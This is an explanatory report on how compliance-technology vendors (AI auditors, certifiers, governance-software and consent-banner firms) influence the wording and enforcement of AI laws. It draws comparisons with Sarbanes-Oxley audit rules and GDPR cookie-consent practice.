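# How compliance-technology vendors shape the wording and enforceability of AI laws

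## Who sells compliance with AI laws, and how they influence the text

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often require a company to show, for example, how a hiring tool's scores differ between men and women, that a high-risk system passed an assessment, or that a synthetic image carries a label. Compliance-technology vendors sell audits and certification of AI systems, software that produces the required documents, consent tools and content labeling. Laws that require more proof bring these vendors more customers, and many vendors help draft such laws or interpret their wording afterwards.

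The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent, as the law professor Katja Langenbucher notes in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), so AI-specific duties there come from states and cities, alongside older statutes on matters such as discrimination in lending. Companies that sell AI governance appeared as early as 2010, and the need for them has since grown significantly, according to the *AI Governance Vendor Report* (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals.

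### The vendors, and how they differ from AI developers

Audit firms sell third-party audits, in which an outside body conducts an examination against stated criteria and reports the result. BABL AI, a specialist firm, has audited AI systems since 2018. The four big accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are moving into the same market.

Certifiers test a product against fixed requirements and issue a certificate. Langenbucher considers the TÜV, a group of German inspection companies, a very likely candidate to become a "notified body" under the AI Act. A notified body is a private or public organisation that an EU member state authorises to carry out conformity assessments, which establish whether a product meets legal requirements.

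Credo AI makes governance software with "policy packs" that guide clients through the AI Act and several voluntary frameworks. TrustArc sells privacy and consent tools. Companies like it developed in response to data-protection law, which also governs much of the data that AI systems use. Digimarc sells digital watermarks, a form of provenance data. Provenance data is attached to or hidden in a file and shows where the file came from and whether AI made it. Other bodies hope a government will designate them to verify AI systems. A California bill sponsored by the non-profit Fathom aimed to create that role.

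AI developers usually want fewer duties. In 2025, this put them at odds with auditors over California's AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and set minimum rules for their conduct. BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, testified in favour, as Werner (2025) reported in *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. BSA (2025), the trade association for business software, opposed the bill and called the auditing field immature. A separate California proposal to require audits of automated decision tools caused a similar split, according to Miller (2025) in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*.

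The two camps have since become harder to tell apart. California's governor had signed AB 1405 by September 2026, and MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed it, along with an Illinois law that requires third-party audits of large developers. Both companies still preferred a single federal standard. So a developer's support for an audit requirement is not evidence that a vendor wrote it.

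### Two commercial motives

Few companies buy an audit unless they have to. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit of an AI system. The auditors ranked clients' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees attributed this unwillingness to legal caution, since a company that looks for bias may find it and then have to act. A mandate removes the obstacle, which gives vendors a motive to favour wide, compulsory duties. New York City's hiring-algorithm law, for instance, led to the creation of a number of audit firms. In the survey, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, while formal accreditation of auditors ranked near the bottom of 13 options. That combination would suit audit firms, but most respondents were not auditors,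 and many were researchers or advocates with no fee at stake, so the survey does not show whether commercial interest or conviction explains the result.

Vendors also have a motive to favour cheap, standard tests that clients will pass. Only 7% of the auditors in the survey used a standardised framework and set of tools; the rest mostly built their own, often for a single use. A test named in a statute would turn that custom work into a repeatable product. Clients also choose and pay their auditors. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study of industry professionals, expected companies to settle for the legal minimum and saw paid certification as a conflict of interest. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* reported that Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants federal standards for AI auditors, warned of a race to the bottom in which companies hire whoever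 ticks the boxes most cheaply.

Concern for their reputation discourages auditors from doing this, because they serve many clients and a scandal with one can make them lose the rest. Langenbucher, who sets out this standard theory, points out that outsiders often cannot see that an auditor failed, that one large fee can matter more to an auditor than its general reputation, and that the new AI specialists have little reputation to lose. The survey gives some support to both the theory and these objections. The auditors whom respondents most admired tended to publish their work, but of 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for a link to their process, only four linked to any results.

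Vendors also disagree about how precisely the law should define audits. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit company Parity, feared that a requirement for "audits" with no further detail would attract disingenuous businesses. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, feared that legislators would define audits too narrowly.

A vendor can want both a larger market and easier rules for its clients. The *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023), which Credo AI's founder gave to a US Senate forum that November, called mandatory disclosure of AI risk evaluations essential and offered Credo AI's own "Trust Reports" as a way to deliver it. That requirement would enlarge the company's market. Singh's other requests would make compliance easier for its clients. She wanted companies to have a say in what counts as acceptable performance, and test environments that would work as a "safe harbor",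 with a grace period before penalties. Yet she also saw value in a new federal authority with power to regulate the largest models, which is hard to read as a request for light enforcement.

### Four routes into a law

The most direct way for a vendor to influence a bill's text is to sponsor the bill. In California an outside group can bring a proposal to a legislator, often with draft language, and then campaign for it. The practice has a long history. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, recount that founders of the firms now called Deloitte and PwC co-wrote Britain's Regulation of Railways Act 1868. The act required a form of double-entry accounts in which their firms specialised, and the firms later became major railway auditors.

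Vendors without a bill of their own testify and file comments. Brown spoke in support of AB 1405 both as head of BABL AI and as a representative of an auditors' association he had helped found. Federal rulemaking is more formal. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and must consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, which counts against the idea that industry takes control of rules by overwhelming officials with technical material.

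The research that Tran and colleagues review is split on whether comments change rules. Some studies find that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have outsized influence on final rules. But Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect itself in court. A vendor's comment in the file, even one the agency quotes, is therefore weak evidence that the vendor influenced the rule.

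Vendors can also influence the rules less visibly, through standards committees. A law such as the AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. Langenbucher describes a draft standard on quality management for AI providers that the European committee modelled on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors can already certify companies against ISO 42001, so those that sell this service gain if the European text stays close to it.

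The last route opens after enactment, when someone has to decide what a vague phrase in the law means in practice. As introduced, AB 1405 required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices". Two years earlier, in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023), New York University researcher Mona Sloane said there was no standard for AI audits. Whoever produces the first widely used procedure can fill such a gap without any vote.

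Privacy law offers a partial precedent. In ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, the law professor Ari Waldman reports what he found by interviewing vendors and watching demonstrations of their products. One trade directory listed 51 privacy-technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in a later edition. Almost 72% at some point marketed their products as generally achieving compliance with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, though most of the products met at most two or three of its many requirements. Engineers often interpreted the law themselves and built their interpretations into code that customers never saw. In IAPP's *Don't think privacy tech vendors are exempt from risk*, TrustArc's general counsel explains that the company writes rules and algorithms to estimate how likely a particular law is to apply, and has to take care that the output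 does not amount to legal advice.

### What makes a law enforceable

A duty is enforceable if someone can apply it in practice. Five questions bring out whether that is so.

1. Whom does the duty cover? If the scope is fuzzy, companies can decide for themselves that they fall outside it.
2. What counts as failing? A duty to "assess bias" with no threshold is met by any assessment, whatever it finds.
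3. Who checks? It may be a regulator, an outside auditor, the company itself or nobody.
4. Who sees the result? An audit report that stays with the client cannot help a rejected job applicant or a court.
5. What does failure cost? In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that clients did not make.

AB 1405, as introduced, was clear about whom it covered but weaker on what counted as failure and how it would be enforced. It covered anyone who performs an AI audit that a state statute requires. An auditor could fail by knowingly misrepresenting something, which is clear but hard to prove, or by departing from best practices, which were not yet settled. The state would keep a public register and a web page for complaints. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists no routine inspections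 or fines among the bill's provisions. The audit report would go to the audited company. The committee also expected the bill to "help promote this burgeoning industry", so benefiting vendors was one of the bill's open purposes.

A law can score well on all five questions and still do little good. A simple numerical test with a fixed fine is easy to enforce, but it allows checkbox compliance, where a company passes the test without reducing the harm the law targets. Precise wording helps both regulators and vendors, but vendors' preference for standard tests becomes a public problem when those tests measure the wrong thing.

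### How to tell influence from coincidence

Vendors benefit from many clauses they had no part in shaping, so a benefit is little evidence of influence. A reasonable test is whether the vendor asked for a wording, the text changed accordingly, and officials or documents connect the two. When the influence comes after enactment, the relevant text is the guidance, standard or court ruling that gives the statute its meaning.

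The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit. In 2023 the European Commission issued rules on how to perform these audits. The final rules include a sentence, absent from the draft, to the effect that the conflict-of-interest provisions should not shut out firms that already audit the platform's accounts. Terzis and colleagues read it as a clear invitation to the big four accounting firms, which had publicly declared their interest in the market. The change favoured these firms, but the researchers cite no submission requesting the sentence and no official explaining it, so influence is plausible but unproven.

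In the same consultation, the platforms Google and Booking.com both objected to the level of assurance that auditors would have to give, but the Commission kept it. Their requests are on the record, yet they also fail the test because no matching change followed.

### Capture, with and without lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve a regulated or interested industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler's classic statement, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry". *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. Under that definition, a policy that happens to enrich an industry is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying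 for a rule that serves the public.

The AI policy experts in their 17 interviews mainly feared that industry would secure weak rules, lopsided rules or no rules at all. They most often pointed to agenda-setting (15 interviews) and direct advocacy (13). This account treats auditors and standards bodies as private regulators that AI companies might influence for their own ends, and hardly as businesses with their own interests.

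*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying and private meetings to disregard of existing law, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Before discussion, the two people coding each article agreed exactly on only 21 of the 100, so the counts depend a good deal on judgement. The researchers don't claim that any mechanism caused any outcome.

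The larger limitation for this report is that Birhane and colleagues focus on "Big AI", meaning a handful of developers and technology giants. They do not treat compliance vendors as a group with interests, and they include independent audits among the remedies. The arguments they record most often are that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape, which an audit firm has little reason to argue. A vendor can benefit from more law of certain kinds, and a study of resistance to regulation will tend to miss that interest.

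The organisations that a law governs can end up supplying its meaning without any lobbying, a process the sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity. Employers respond to an ambiguous statute by creating visible structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which personnel officers and lawyers come to regard as compliance. Judges see the same structures everywhere and start to infer from their presence alone that the employer did not discriminate. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of judicial deference grew over time.

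Waldman applied Edelman's theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), arguing that trainings, audits and paper trails are now treated as privacy itself. In his account, companies can buy the symbols of compliance that Edelman's employers built in-house. Courts have not yet produced a comparable body of rulings on AI laws, so extending the theory to AI rests on analogy, though a fairly close one. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer to such symbols when plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on features of an organisation that the judge could not observe. Both conditions apply to a rejected job applicant who challenges a scoring algorithm.

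## Sarbanes-Oxley: auditors, reporting software and the internal-control rule

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs how companies listed in the United States report their finances and who audits the reports. It created a large new market for accounting firms. Listed companies must disclose what they pay their auditors, so outsiders can track these payments more closely than they can under any AI law so far. Some people who draft AI rules want an AI regulator modeled on the act's audit regulator, and one proposal for New York City's hiring-algorithm law reused the act's definition of auditor independence.

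Enron, an energy-trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collected about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen employees shredded Enron files, clients left, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. That June WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to a fraud of several billion dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

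### The ban on consulting for audit clients

Critics blamed Andersen's failure partly on its consulting income, since an auditor who hopes to sell other services to a client has a reason not to upset the client. The act bars accounting firms from selling nine kinds of service to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and outsourced internal auditing.

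The accounting profession opposed these limits. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed similar ones in 2000, three of the five largest firms campaigned against them and the agency settled for a weaker rule. In 2002 the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, unsuccessfully fought the Senate bill on which Congress based most of the act.

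The ban coincided with a change in what companies paid their audit firms for. Accounting Today's *Audit fees up for DJIA firms* covers 23 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Audits made up about 65% of what these companies paid their audit firms in 2004, up from 30% four years earlier. Part of that increase came from higher audit fees, so it overstates how much consulting declined.

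Audit firms may still consult for companies they do not audit. Three of the four remaining large firms sold their consulting arms around this time, but Deloitte kept its own and later bought others, according to an article on ProMarket. Its author also argues, in a passage that the Tax Justice Network quotes, that regulators rarely enforced the independence rules, old or new. The list of banned services made clear what counted as a breach, but on this account firms seldom faced consequences for one.

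### How a short clause became a detailed audit

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is fewer than 200 words long. Under part (a), managers must assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. Internal controls are the routines that keep accounts accurate, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also record it. Under part (b), the company's outside auditor must "attest to, and report on" the managers' assessment. A 1991 banking law already imposed something similar on larger banks. The Act did not define "effective" or specify how much an auditor had to test.

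The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) requires managers to judge their controls against a suitable, recognised framework. The SEC named one framework that qualified, published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations that includes the AICPA. The framework's five components are the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Companies could choose another framework, but most chose COSO's.

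Coopers & Lybrand, an audit firm that later merged into PwC, drafted that framework for COSO in 1992. A private text from the accounting profession thus became the usual measure of compliance with a federal duty, much as a technical standard can for an AI law. The drafters could not have had section 404 in mind, since it was enacted ten years later. The firms' advantage here came from having a document ready, and can be explained without any lobbying for the clause.

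The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit regulator that the act set up to write audit standards and inspect audit firms, wrote the rules for auditors. "Attest" could have meant only checking that managers had made their assessment sensibly. The board's *Background and Basis for Conclusions* has a section on whether to call the work an "audit" or an "attestation", and the board chose "audit". Its Auditing Standard 2, which the SEC approved in June 2004, required auditors to test the controls themselves and give separate opinions on the managers' assessment and the controls. Auditors had to trace at least one transaction of every major type through the company's systems, and their own testing had to supply the main evidence.

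Accounting firms were well represented in the comments on these rules. The PCAOB (2004) reported receiving ten comment letters on the changes that fitted its older rules to Standard 2, and the writers included eight of the largest registered firms. The SEC's *Comments on PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) lists letters about the standard itself from KPMG and Ernst & Young, and from companies that would have to pay for the audits, such as Allstate and Altria. The firms got the broad reading of "attest", which meant more billable hours, but their letters may not have been the cause. The board was set up in the wake of Enron and had its own reasons to ask for more testing.

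Standard 2 required auditors to report a "material weakness" where there was "more than a remote likelihood" that the controls would miss a material misstatement. In accounting usage, anything above remote is at least reasonably possible, but many auditors read "remote" in its everyday sense and looked for very unlikely failures, producing extensive documentation in the process. Treasury & Risk's *SEC approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007) describes the first years as a costly and time-consuming "documentation free-for-all".

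Auditing Standard 5 replaced Standard 2 in 2007. The board changed the threshold to a "reasonable possibility", which had the same technical meaning as the old wording, hoping auditors would apply it as intended. It also dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment, told auditors to start with the company as a whole and work down to the riskiest accounts, and gave them more room to rely on other people's tests. In its order approving the standard, the SEC (2007) noted that auditors were to tailor their work to smaller and less complex companies, and that the text was less detailed and specific than before.

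By then the audit firms had formed a lobby, the Center for Audit Quality, with about 800 member firms, and it wrote to the SEC about the draft. The PCAOB received 175 comment letters. A board member's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals* describes most of them as supportive, though some writers thought the board had loosened the audit too much and others not enough. Standard 5 cut work that the firms were selling, which is evidence against the view that they controlled the board. The simpler explanation is that companies complained about their audit bills and the regulators listened.

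Standard 2 is the part of the regime that most deserves to be called box-ticking. Because it was precise, inspectors could easily see whether an auditor had done the steps, and auditors responded by doing all of them everywhere, even where little could go wrong.

### The bill

The SEC estimated that its 2003 rule would cost about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, according to a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In March 2005 Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, published a survey of 217 companies that had just completed their first year under the rule. They had spent an average of $4.36 million each: $1.34 million on their own staff's time, $1.72 million on consultants, software and other outside help, and $1.30 million on the auditor's attestation.

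The two figures are not directly comparable, because the SEC's estimate left out the auditor's fee and averaged across all companies, including small ones, while the companies in the survey had average revenue of about $5 billion. The surveyed companies also had an interest in complaining about the cost. But even without the auditor's fee, the surveyed cost was more than 30 times the SEC's estimate, and company size can hardly explain all of that difference. The SEC made its estimate before anyone had written the standard that determined how much work the statute's brief wording would require.

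Consultants and software sellers received more of the money than auditors did, but the auditors' share is easier to trace. Audit fees at the 23 Dow companies rose by roughly 40% in 2004, to $533 million, Accounting Today reported, using Wall Street Journal figures. That was nearly twice the previous year's percentage rise. The ProMarket article calls the attestation requirement an enormous windfall for the firms. The profession had opposed the bill and lost the fight over consulting, but every large listed company now had to buy an attestation from an audit firm each year.

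The average total cost for companies that needed an attestation fell 19% after the 2007 reforms, from $2.87 million a year to $2.33 million, according to an SEC survey of financial executives in the winter of 2008 to 2009. The figures are self-reported, and some of the saving would have come anyway as companies got used to the work, but the fall is consistent with the regulators' aims.

### Companies without an outside check

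Small companies never had to pay for the auditor's attestation. The SEC first applied the rule to companies worth more than $75 million, for financial years ending from June 2004, according to a FindLaw summary of the rule, and then repeatedly postponed the auditor's part for smaller companies. In 2010, while Congress was debating a permanent exemption for them, the Center for Audit Quality and other groups told the senators in charge, Christopher Dodd and Richard Shelby, in a letter that the exemption would weaken protection for investors, The Accountant reported. Congress passed it anyway, in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million whose publicly held shares were worth less than $700 million.

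In 2017 the accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated how many small exempt companies had reported sound controls between 2007 and 2014 when they probably had weak ones. Exemption saved the companies about $388 million in audit fees over the period. But the researchers also estimated that companies that left weak controls unrepaired earned $719 million less, and that a $935 million fall in market value came later than it would have if companies had reported honestly.

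The estimated saving is fairly reliable because audit fees are public. The estimated losses depend on misreporting that was inferred rather than directly observed, and a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves a loss from one group of investors to another. The study supports the auditors' main claim, that managers who assess their own controls will sometimes wrongly report them as effective, but it gives weaker support to the claim that an attestation is worth its price at every small company.

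That argument resumed in May 2026, when the SEC proposed raising the cut-off for the attestation from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). New listings would be exempt for five years, even technology companies worth more than $1 trillion. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* cites the agency's estimate that 26.7% of its filers would become exempt. That is about 60% of the companies now subject to the requirement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*. Managers would still have to assess their own controls, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes, but in most companies no outsider would check their assessment.

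Accounting firms have more than $400 million in fees at stake, according to a Financial Times calculation reported in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). That is an average of about $235,000 for each of the roughly 1,700 companies that the exemption would newly cover. In its *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality accepts the goal of simpler rules but opposes the five-year exemption for new listings of any size, and argues that more complex technology makes independent checks more necessary.

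People with no audit fees to lose make much the same case, so it is hard to dismiss as a trade defending its income. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, objected that investors would get less information, of lower quality and later. The law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simplification, but in his comment letter he doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt most public companies from a regime that Congress designed for public companies. The audit lobby has asked for a wide mandate at each stage, but it has mostly lost in Washington since 2004 and the mandate has shrunk. The requirement is profitable for the lobby's members and of some use to investors.

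### Who audits the auditors

Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work. The PCAOB replaced those reviews with inspections by people who do not work for rival firms. Its inspectors visit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years, and the board must publish a report on each inspection. Few of the AI audit laws in this report include anything comparable.

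Inspectors sample mostly riskier audits and look for cases where the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. The share of inspected audits with this fault is the usual measure of a firm's performance. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
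| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Because inspectors pick risky audits, these rates overstate how often audits fail in general. In a deficient audit, the auditor has not done enough to know whether the company's accounts are right. The accounts are not necessarily wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors found fault with a larger share of brokerage firms' audits, 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

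The improvement at the Big Four may be real. Ernst & Young attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that a drop like Ernst & Young's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. He would have expected a combined rate of 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or the selection of audits to inspect changed.

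Kramer bases his suspicion on the reports' dates. The board dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but the 2026 reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to contest its findings before the board, so the spread could mean that some challenges succeeded. The act makes that process confidential, so outsiders can't confirm this, and Kramer himself describes his theory as one speculation on top of another. He finds it even less plausible that four firms transformed their audit practices at the same time. He also notes that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and that neither agency has said whether they recused themselves.

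The confidentiality rules also weaken the system. If inspectors criticise a firm's own quality controls, the board may publish the criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months, according to the PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to fix faults, but it keeps the criticism from clients and investors in the meantime.

In 2025 the House voted to abolish the audit regulator, the PCAOB, through a clause in a budget bill, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. In June, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wanted to revamp the inspection programme. The same month, the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert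 to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved an amended quality-control standard on November 2, to take effect on December 15, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

In August the board was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the board still names investor protection as its mission and promises to detect poor audits faster. It has set a 2027 budget of $350 million, which needs the SEC's approval, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

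Public inspection is the strongest form of oversight in the act because newspapers report the failure rates of audit firms that do poor work alongside those of their competitors. But it depends on a regulator whose members, budget and rules all need SEC approval, so the SEC can lighten oversight without any change to the statute.

### Software sellers and machine-readable reports

Section 404 also created business for software companies. Workiva, an Iowa firm founded in 2008 as WebFilings, sells tools for preparing SEC filings and documenting internal controls. Much of its early growth came from a separate 2009 SEC rule that required companies to tag the figures in their financial statements in XBRL, a computer-readable reporting language.

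These sellers lobbied mainly through a trade group, the Data Transparency Coalition (later the Data Coalition), which formed in 2012 with WebFilings among its backers. It campaigned for a bill to make US financial regulators collect reports in common, machine-readable formats. A first version reached Congress in 2015, and the Financial Data Transparency Act passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires regulators to adopt data standards that make the information searchable and machine-readable, and that are non-proprietary or available under an open licence.

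The coalition publicly asked for years for roughly what Congress enacted, so the request and the result match more closely than they do for the auditors and section 404. But others supported its argument too, including legislators who wanted open government data for their own reasons, and the licensing clause prevents any vendor from owning the format. Vendors also did not get everything that would have suited them, since the act does not require regulators to collect new information. After local governments complained about the cost of tagging their bond documents, Congress also allowed the SEC to scale down the requirements for smaller bodies.

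A duty to file in a set format is among the easiest to enforce, since a computer can reject a file that breaks the rules. It also makes reports easier to search and compare, which helps regulators and investors. But a file with a false revenue figure can pass every format check, so the data tags add nothing to the assurance an auditor is supposed to give. Nine federal agencies proposed joint standards under the Financial Data Transparency Act in August 2024 but missed its December 2024 deadline for final ones.

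## GDPR: consent-banner companies and the meaning of consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It does not mention consent banners or require websites to buy one. But *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 254,148 popular websites in 31 countries and found that 67% showed a banner. Outside suppliers provided at least 67% of those banners.

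The consent-banner companies turned a few words of law into buttons, default settings and code, and most of their influence on what consent means in practice came after the law had passed. Unlike the accounting firms that profited from Sarbanes-Oxley, which followed a regulator's audit standard, they had no such standard.

### What counts as consent

The cookie rule is older than the GDPR and comes from the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law on the confidentiality of electronic communications. Since a 2009 amendment, websites have needed a visitor's opt-in consent before they store or read information on the visitor's device, unless the information is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. The most familiar example is a cookie, a small file that a site stores in the browser. An online shop can remember the contents of a basket without asking, but an advertiser that wants to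 follow the visitor from site to site needs consent.

The directive takes its definition of consent from data-protection law, so since 2018 the GDPR's definition has applied to cookies too. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, explain what the main terms require of a banner:

- **Freely given:** visitors have a real choice, so refusing must be about as easy as accepting.
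- **Specific:** visitors can agree to one purpose and refuse another. An "accept all" button is lawful only alongside that option.
- **Informed:** the banner names the organisations that will use the data and says what they will use it for.
- **Unambiguous:** visitors do something clear, such as clicking a button. Scrolling down the page does not count, and neither does leaving a pre-ticked box alone.
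- **Withdrawable:** under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pre-ticked boxes did not give valid consent even under the law before the GDPR. The GDPR therefore changed the law less in 2018 than the rush to install banners suggests. The 2025 study attributes the rush to fear of the GDPR's fines, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, regulators did little about online tracking for the first few years.

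National regulators also disagreed on details. Closing a banner counts as a refusal in France but not in Sweden. The Danish regulator treats a green "accept" button as an unlawful nudge, while most others have no stated view on colour. A company selling one banner across Europe had to pick an interpretation or leave the choice to its customers.

### How a consent platform works

A consent management platform is software that asks website visitors for consent, stores their answers and passes them on. After the website owner adds it to the site's pages, it works in four steps.

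1. The software uses the visitor's IP address to estimate which country's law applies, and checks the browser for an earlier choice.
2. If it finds no valid choice, it shows the banner. The first page usually has an "accept all" button and sometimes a "reject all" button. Further pages list the purposes and the companies that want the data.
3. It saves the answer.
4. It sends the answer to the site's advertising tools, including those for real-time bidding, an automated auction in which advertisers compete to show an advert to that visitor.

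Website owners choose many of a consent banner's settings, which makes it unclear who is responsible. A vendor can claim that it only supplies a tool, and an owner can claim to have relied on an expert. The vendor also has a commercial reason to favour acceptance, because sites funded by advertising want as many visitors as possible to accept. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) reported in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* that OneTrust, one of the largest vendors, advertised banners that would "maximize user opt-in".

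### The Transparency and Consent Framework

IAB Europe is a non-profit association that represents the digital advertising industry. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, it published the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a common format for collecting consent and sharing it with advertisers.

In the version that Matte and colleagues studied, each part of the TCF format corresponded to part of the legal test. The banner showed visitors five standard purposes so that their consent would be specific. A public list of registered advertisers, 550 of them by October 2019, was meant to keep visitors informed. To make the choice unambiguous, the TCF policy required consent platforms to create a signal only after a clear action by the user. The platform then encoded the result in a short text called the consent string, which recorded the permitted purposes and advertisers and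 the platform that collected the answer. Any advertiser on the page could read it.

The format solved a coordination problem, since a single page can involve hundreds of companies that need the same answer. It was weaker on the requirement that consent be "informed". In the 2020 study, the sites that listed their advertising partners had a median of 315, and reading the descriptions would have taken about 32 minutes per site. The French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, had already criticised the standard purposes as vague in a decision against the advertising company Vectaury.

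Like the COSO framework for internal controls, the TCF is a private text that became a usual way of meeting a public duty. IAB Europe's influence is easier to establish than that of COSO's drafters because it wrote the TCF with the law in mind, on behalf of an industry whose income depended on users' answers to consent requests. The TCF determined what participating sites asked users and what answers advertisers received, so IAB Europe did not need to change the wording of the GDPR. Its influence was limited to sites that used the format, and only 11.7% of the consent platforms in the 2025 survey showed signs of using it.

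### What the early studies found

The 2020 study by Nouwens and colleagues looked for banners from the five most common vendors on the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK, and analysed 680 of them. To meet the study's minimum standard, a site had to obtain consent through a clear act, make rejecting everything take no more clicks than accepting everything, and leave all optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, 56% pre-ticked optional purposes or companies, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent.

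Vendors' set-up menus contributed to non-compliant consent banners. Some menus let customers choose implied consent, which is never valid in the EU, even after they had asked the software to check for EU visitors. But for four of the five vendors, the researchers also found at least some sites with a minimally compliant banner. Website owners therefore share the blame, since those products could produce one.

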